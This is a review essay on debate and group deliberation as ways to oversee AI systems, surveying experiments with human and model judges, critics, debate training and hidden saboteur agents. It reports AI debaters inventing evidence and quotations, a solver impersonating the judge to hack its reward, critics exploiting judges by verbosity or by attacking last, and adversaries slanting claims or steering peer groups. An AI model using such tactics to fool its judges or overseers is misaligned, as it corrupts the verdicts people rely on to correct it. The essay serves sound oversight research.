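*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) analyses debate as cheap talk, the game theory term for communication that requires no sacrifice from the speaker. If the debaters would say the same things whichever answer was true, the judge does best to ignore them. If the judge ignores them, neither debater gains by being more informative. This is an equilibrium, so competition between debaters does not by itself guarantee a better verdict. Debates need not reach this equilibrium,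 and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have run debates that did inform the judge.

In one set of experiments, pairs of language models looked for errors in another model's answers. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models alone, on a measure that rewards catching errors more than avoiding false alarms. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Asking them to help each other inform the judge worked better and, on average, beat the better model alone. But the theory behind this cooperative version assumes that both participants want to inform the judge, and an overseer who suspects an adversary cannot rely on that.

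### Predictable mistakes by the judge

Predictable mistakes by a judge are a bigger problem than random ones. Suppose the judge of the 1,024 numbers gets 1% of additions wrong. If the mistakes are random, the judge can repeat the disputed addition several times and take the most common result. But if the judge always gets the same ten additions wrong, and a dishonest debater knows which, the debater can put its false step in one of them. The honest debater will point to the false step and still lose, so a judge who is right about 99% of additions can be wrong about every total the dishonest debater defends.

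Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine this danger in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary of their analysis, a judge's systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, so it is crucial to test the worst claims an adversary could steer a debate towards as well as typical ones. A diverse jury might reduce the risk. In the addition example, if three judges each got a different ten additions wrong, their majority vote would always be right, but three copies of one judge would all make the same errors. Irving also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and discusses protocol changes that would partly mitigate it.

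### Human judges

Early successes came from debates in which the judge lacked some of the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about a story that they could read and the judge could not, so a debater could help simply by quoting the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a judge answering alone. When no evidence was hidden from the judge, debate offered little benefit over that baseline, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

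Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden evidence, collecting 507 judgments from people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. In each condition, about half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The researchers assigned the consultant each statement in turn, so it defended the false one about half the time.

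| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). The judges who questioned a consultant became more confident but no more accurate.

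The 16-point rise for single judges is less impressive than it looks because they started well below 50%, and part of the rise may be a return towards chance after an unlucky start. Their final score is consistent with 53 right answers from 92 judges, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size. The evidence that debate beat consultancy therefore comes from how much the judges improved, not from their final accuracy.

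Voting gave a clearer result, but Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from the same judges' answers, so it does not independently confirm the first result. The effect of voting was about as large as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. Judges in the combined sample were right 61% of the time after a debate, and three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 67% by majority vote. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

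Weighting votes by confidence makes sense for honest judges. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But an adversary on the jury could claim to be certain without penalty, and the researchers did not test this.

### Model judges and outnumbered jurors

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant. Consultancy also made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

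The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, which left little for a debate to add. To test whether debate could correct a mistaken judge, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, but the other three large models did not change significantly. These instructions are an imperfect substitute for real beliefs. The researchers told the judge to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason, so a judge that kept a false belief may only have been following instructions.

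A further problem with panels of identical judges was that, during discussion, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. In panels of three, the judges who were right had also reported more confidence before the discussion than those who were wrong, so greater doubt does not explain why they gave way.

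This pattern reversed when the panels included different models with different assigned personalities. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave way in 11.1% of cases and wrong ones in 27.8%. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was statistically significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). Carro and colleagues cannot tell whether the models or the personalities were responsible. The risk for an overseer is that an honest debater convinces one juror, who then gives way to colleagues who share a mistake. Voting without discussion avoids this, although it did not significantly improve accuracy for model judges either.

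### Critics who are free to agree

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of reward labels, the verdicts that determine which answers a model is rewarded for in training. A weaker model judged solutions to coding problems and visual logic puzzles after reading a proposer's defence of the solution and the opinion of a critic that was free to agree with the proposer. The proposer and critic ran on the same model. The table compares debate with consultancy on a score that weights correct and faulty solutions equally. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in debate for which the judge had worked through the solution itself.

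| Task | Debater and judge | Change from consultancy | Judge checked the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 98% |
| Coding | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4, not significant | 31% |
| Coding | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% |

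Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from faulty ones. In the two pairings that showed no gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those pairings also checked solutions less once a critic had joined. The gpt-oss judge worked through the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in 31% under debate, where it tended to summarise the critic's opinion. With five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot say whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more, or separate either from general ability. Their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds maths problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

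Most of the benefit came from rejecting faulty solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer faulty solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The extra computing time does not explain the result, because adding a second consultant, who proposed and defended a separate solution, did not provide the same benefit on the coding problems.

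These experiments did not require the critic to attack, so they show the value of an honest critic. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so an overseer who trusted the critic could have used its opinion as the verdict. A judge is worth adding only if the critic might be dishonest, which these experiments did not test.

### Training against an opponent

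A model in training tends to exploit mistakes in whatever scores its answers, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic. The solver's reward was the share r of the judge's eight votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. The critic was an adversarial participant because it gained from a rejection whether or not the solution was right.

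Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held steady. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because an overseer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

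The critic exploited the judge as well. In early trials without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They also tried a weakened judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

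The critic's instructions made little difference. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so late in training, because the reward favoured attack. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The critic kept inventing flaws, and the judge's verdicts were worse. The solver soon stopped following its instruction and still reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

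Wells and colleagues also found that debate can improve a model in training even when the judge's verdicts are poor. Their proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In four-turn debates, the critic learned to agree with the proposal at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct proposals, yet the proposals kept improving. These results come from a single set of training runs, but there is a plausible mechanism. If a judge accepts 10% of correct proposals and 2% of wrong ones, correct proposals still receive five times as much reward on average. But when 74% of proposals are correct, only about a third of that judge's verdicts are right. An overseer could use such a debate to train a model but not to decide whether a particular program is safe to run.

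It is unclear how much the critic's drive to win contributes. Arcadia Alignment studied this without training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each of 28 coding, logic and proof problems, the group sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then simulated a proposer that favours the solutions the judge rates highest and a critic that favours the most damaging critiques. On the coding problems, selecting solutions this way lowered accuracy, but adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on average. Replacing the critic with extra thinking time for the proposer gave worse results on coding and logic but better results on proofs.

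Kenton and colleagues found instead that critics that did not train alongside the solver gave results no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because selecting from a few dozen samples puts much less pressure on a judge than long training does. An ordinary critic may be enough until the solver learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment also calls its result on critic selection inconclusive, since the method could not detect small effects.

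### Assigned and sincere adversaries

Most of these experiments create a dishonest debater by assigning it a side. Such a debater may be easier to beat than one that believes what it says. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured the opinions of four models on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, arguing both sides of each question. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion.

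This seems to support the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 84% of the time, regardless of which debater argued for it. Language models tend to agree with one another, so a debater that defended its own opinion was probably often defending the judge's too. When another model compared individual arguments without being told which side each debater believed, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. Insincere arguments are not necessarily worse, and training may remove any disadvantage they have.

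The 2025 study could not measure accuracy because its questions had no right answers, but its results suggest a problem for debates about facts. If both debaters share a misconception, the one assigned the truth has to argue against its own belief, so any advantage of sincerity goes to the one defending the falsehood. The debaters also preferred to defend whichever side they expected the judge to favour, so letting them choose their positions does not ensure that they argue for what they believe.

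An adversary may also care about something other than the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually choose among several true arguments that would all win. In their mathematical model, a debater can slant its claims slightly in every round with little effect on its chance of winning, while the extra information it passes to the judge accumulates. Checking the final verdict would not reveal this.

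### What the dishonest debater adds

An opponent that must attack every proposal is honest when the proposal is wrong and dishonest when it is right. The improvements described above came mainly from catching wrong proposals, where the opponent is the honest debater and the proposal's defender is the dishonest one.

Requiring a critic to attack also makes its objections less informative. Suppose 26% of programs are faulty, and a critic that is free to agree objects to 70% of the faulty programs and 5% of the sound ones. Its objection raises the probability of a fault from 26% to 83%, even before the judge reads the reasons. If the critic always objects, the probability stays at 26%, and the judge has to rely entirely on the argument. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment stopped conceding during training, so its objections lost much of this signal.

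The dishonest side could still help by forcing the honest side to explain itself better. If so, later rounds of a debate should improve the verdict. Elasky and colleagues found that they did not. Verdicts after a full debate matched those after the opening statements in 94% to 99% of cases. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an extra reply did help the weakened judge, but probably at least partly by undoing the damage from the critic's bluffs.

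Requiring a critic to object is better justified when a critic free to agree would share the proposer's mistake. If both are copies of one model, the critic may approve a faulty program for the same reason that the proposer wrote it. A critic that has to object will at least search for a fault. In training, opposition also gives the proposer an incentive to prepare for attacks that a friendly reviewer would never make.

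To isolate this contribution, researchers could give the same proposals to the same judge with two kinds of critic, one free to agree and one obliged to object. Both should run on the same model, with the same computing time and word limit, and the judge should know which kind it is hearing. Neither kind should always speak last, because the judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study favoured whoever spoke second. Comparing the results would show how many extra mistakes compulsory opposition catches and how many more sound proposals it leads the judge to reject. A training experiment would need a similar pair of critics that learn at the same rate, one rewarded for every rejection and the other for correct assessments.

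Existing comparisons don't show whether a critic required to oppose the proposer makes verdicts more accurate than one free to agree. Comparing debate with consultancy shows the value of adding any critic at all. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a measure of how far a procedure favours truth-telling over deception, but a procedure in which the truth usually wins might do better still without the deceiver. On present evidence, an overseer who wants a single verdict should start with a critic who is free to agree, preferably from a different model family than the proposer, and require opposition only if tests show that this critic misses the proposer's mistakes.

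## Open and hidden dissenters in group deliberation

In a deliberating group, the people or models who argue about a question also decide it. They read one another's arguments, may change their answers, and then settle on a verdict by agreement or by vote. Unlike a debate, this process has no separate judge, so a dissenter can change the verdict both by voting and by persuading the other voters.

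A group has reason to treat an objection from a devil's advocate differently from the same objection raised by a saboteur. A devil's advocate has to object, so its objection alone is no evidence that the group is wrong. A saboteur passes for an honest colleague, so the group counts its disagreement as evidence even before anyone has examined its reasons.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. When the third disagreed, the participant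 learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both conditions, so only the apparent motive differed. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. The new experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and it compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. One held the assigned position, one opposed it, and one had a real opinion that nobody knew. Sincere dissent worked better than all three, including the advocate who believed the assigned position, which suggests that the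 assigned role itself was the problem.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so one dissenter, even a wrong one, frees the others to disagree.

Assigned dissent may still be better than none. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites reviews that found devil's advocacy and similar techniques improve group decisions. The paper adds that the improvement may come from the structure these techniques give a discussion rather than from the dissent.

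### A wrong consensus with scattered evidence

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested sincere dissent in 135 groups of three students. Each group had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven advantages and three disadvantages, while each of the others had four advantages and six disadvantages. In most groups, each student saw only part of this evidence, in which the best candidate had three advantages and three disadvantages and each of the others had four advantages and two disadvantages. Most students therefore initially favoured a wrong candidate.

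The researchers then put the students into groups according to these first preferences.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the evidence | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Dissent seemed to help even when the dissenter was also wrong. The evidence is moderate, since the reported p-value is 0.044 but an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.065. Dissent plausibly helped by making groups work harder. On average, groups with any disagreement talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the evidence, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. The groups with disagreement also said more about the best candidate, which statistically accounted for their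 better choices.

A dissenter who favoured the right candidate helped much more (p = 0.001). The earlier study *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) could not separate this effect from the effect of disagreement itself, because it had only three candidates. Whenever each of the three members favoured a different candidate, one of them had to be right.

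These dissenters could win a prize only if their group chose correctly, and they were free to change their minds, so they were not adversaries. The experiment also could not show how much harm dissent does when a group is right from the start, because every group that had only partial evidence and began in agreement had agreed on a wrong candidate.

### A language model as devil's advocate

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar hiring task to test whether a language model could improve a group's discussion. In each of 138 groups, three strangers chatted online and chose one of three candidates for a professorship. The right candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the other two had three each, but no member saw all the ratings.

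A third of the groups had no help. In another third, GPT-5 sent messages to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. The model was not given the candidates' ratings in advance. As the chat went on, it scored how useful each of three interventions would be: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it sent that intervention. The devil's advocate message named the candidate the group was leaning towards and gave reasons to prefer another.

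Without help, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With the model, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%), both when its messages were public and when they were private. The improvement was significant in each condition (p = 0.022).

The effect of the devil's advocate message cannot be separated from that of the other interventions, because no group received only that message or only the other two. Summaries reached nearly every participant in the groups with a model, while the devil's advocate message reached 56% of participants in the private condition and 76% in the public one. Comparing groups that received the message with those that did not would be misleading, because the model tended to send it when a group had agreed quickly.

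Some results suggest that the model helped groups agree rather than disagree. Groups with the model sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement and were more likely to vote unanimously. Only a unanimous vote for the right candidate counted as a success, so part of the gain may come from groups that already leaned towards that candidate. Each member's own evidence favoured a different candidate, so groups were unlikely to start with a shared mistake for a devil's advocate to correct.

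The message was only partly open devil's advocacy. Participants knew that an AI assistant was speaking, but the researchers told the model not to say what kind of intervention it was making, so participants didn't know it was arguing against their consensus on purpose. The researchers also told it not to invent ratings, whereas a saboteur could invent them, or do harm just by withholding real ones. For example, one member held two of the best candidate's four exceptional ratings. Without them, that candidate would have appeared to have two, against three for each rival. In the pilot experiment, by contrast, the best candidate would still have looked slightly better than the others if any one member had withheld evidence.

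Sharing the evidence did not guarantee a good decision. In 15 of the groups without help, all three members learned enough from the discussion to identify the right candidate, but only nine of these groups chose that candidate unanimously.

Participants' satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a model sent counterarguments to 12 groups of four after about every eight messages. Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision, but the researchers did not measure whether the decisions were better.

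### Hidden adversaries among a model's peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden dissenters in a simpler setting. A representative agent read a question, along with answers and short reasons from five peers, and then gave the final answer. From zero to five of the peers were adversaries who argued for the same wrong answer, and the representative did not know that any of them were adversaries. The table shows the representative's accuracy on 200 economics and psychology questions with ten options each. In each column, all the agents were copies of one model.

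| Adversaries among the five peers | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 57.0% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 44.5% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 0.5% | 40.0% |

Most of the six models Ko and colleagues tested withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply when adversaries became the majority. With five adversaries, Gemma scored far below the 10% expected from random guessing, so it was evidently following its peers. Relying on the representative was still safer than taking a simple vote. If three of five peers back the same wrong answer, a majority vote among them is always wrong, but GPT-4o as the representative was right 66% of the time.

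These results give no evidence that an adversary improves the final answer. Ko and colleagues divided the full set of 1,400 knowledge questions into four subject groups. Adding one adversary raised a model's accuracy in a subject group by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it.

More capable adversaries did more damage. The researchers did not tell the representative which models its peers were, so it could judge their competence only from what they wrote. With three adversaries, Qwen2.5 7B answered 29.9% of the knowledge questions correctly against its own copies and 22.6% against the larger Qwen2.5 14B. When the larger model was the representative, its accuracy was 31.3% against its own copies and 37.4% against the smaller model. General ability was not the only factor, since GPT-4o adversaries reduced Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy slightly less than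 Qwen2.5 14B adversaries did. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model may find arguments from its own family more persuasive.

These models are much less capable than current ones, but better reasoning may not solve the problem. The reasoning model o4-mini's score on one set of questions about social stereotypes fell from 98.6% with two GPT-4o adversaries to 66.8% with three.

The instructions probably encouraged some of this conformity. Ko and colleagues told the representative to base its answer on the peers' responses and not to explain its reasoning, which gave most of the models little chance to check the arguments. They also didn't warn it about adversaries. A warning might have helped, as one helped traders discount manipulators' bids, but it might also have made the representative distrust honest peers.

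### Conformity without an adversary

Models also abandon right answers when all their peers are honest. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three models answer questions, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over two rounds. They tested ten combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of questions. In 21 of the 30 cases, a majority vote after the discussion was less accurate than a vote on the first answers. The largest drop in accuracy was from 40.0% to 28.0%.

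When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when none of their peers shared it. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for being correct did not significantly reduce this, but the payoff was hypothetical, unlike a trader's profit.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, measured conformity in logic puzzles where models had to work out which characters always tell the truth, which always lie and which may do either. Most teams had three models, which discussed one character at a time. Models that began in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among models that began in an incorrect majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so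 in only 3.6%.

Teams rarely overturned a wrong majority, but doing so contributed more to their final accuracy than any other kind of change. This is partly expected, because a team that already has the right answer has little to gain. Teams whose members disagreed at first also finished with higher accuracy. Some of this benefit may have come from a supervisor model, such as GPT-5, that broke remaining ties.

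Discussion helped much more on these puzzles than in the experiments of Wynn and colleagues. On puzzles with four characters, the share of fully correct solutions rose from 17% to 69%. One likely reason is that a model can check a logical argument step by step. This fits the results of Wynn and colleagues, where discussion improved six of the ten groups on maths problems but none on common-sense questions.

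### When a dissenter helps and when it harms

The value of dissent depends on how often the group is already right. Suppose its first consensus is right with probability q and stands unless someone dissents. If dissent corrects a wrong consensus with probability c and overturns a right one with probability h, it changes the group's accuracy by

(1 − q)c − qh

The rates that Wu and colleagues measured give a rough idea of when dissent helps, although they describe individual models in ordinary discussions, not the effect of adding a dissenter. Suppose h is 3% and the first consensus is right 74% of the time. If c is 30%, as for GPT-5 mini, dissent raises accuracy by about 5.6 percentage points. If c is 3.6%, as for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, dissent lowers it by about 1.3 points. At GPT-5 mini's rate, dissent would raise accuracy unless the first consensus was right more than about 91% of the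 time. At Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate, that threshold is about 55%.

A dissenter can correct a wrong consensus only if someone in the group has evidence against it and the others can recognise that evidence. In the pilot experiment, the three members together always had enough evidence to find the best candidate, so even a mistaken dissenter could help by prolonging the discussion. If five copies of a model share a misconception and none has evidence against it, a longer discussion is unlikely to help.

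Dissent does the most harm when the group's answer is right but few members hold it, or when they cannot show why it is right. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a model was most likely to give up a right answer when no other model agreed with it. One saboteur may therefore make little difference when four members agree and can explain why, but may change the verdict of a narrowly divided group.

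A saboteur who knows the truth also chooses to dissent only when the group is right, which leaves the group with the loss qh and no gain. When the group is wrong, the saboteur can agree, and its support makes it harder for an honest member to speak up. A devil's advocate, by contrast, challenges right and wrong consensuses alike, so the errors it corrects can outweigh the harm it does.

Overseers can limit this damage by recording every member's answer before the discussion. They can then see which verdicts the discussion reversed and ask what new evidence justified each reversal. This check would not reveal a saboteur who supported a wrong consensus from the start. An openly assigned devil's advocate could still challenge that consensus, though probably less effectively than a member who sincerely disagreed.
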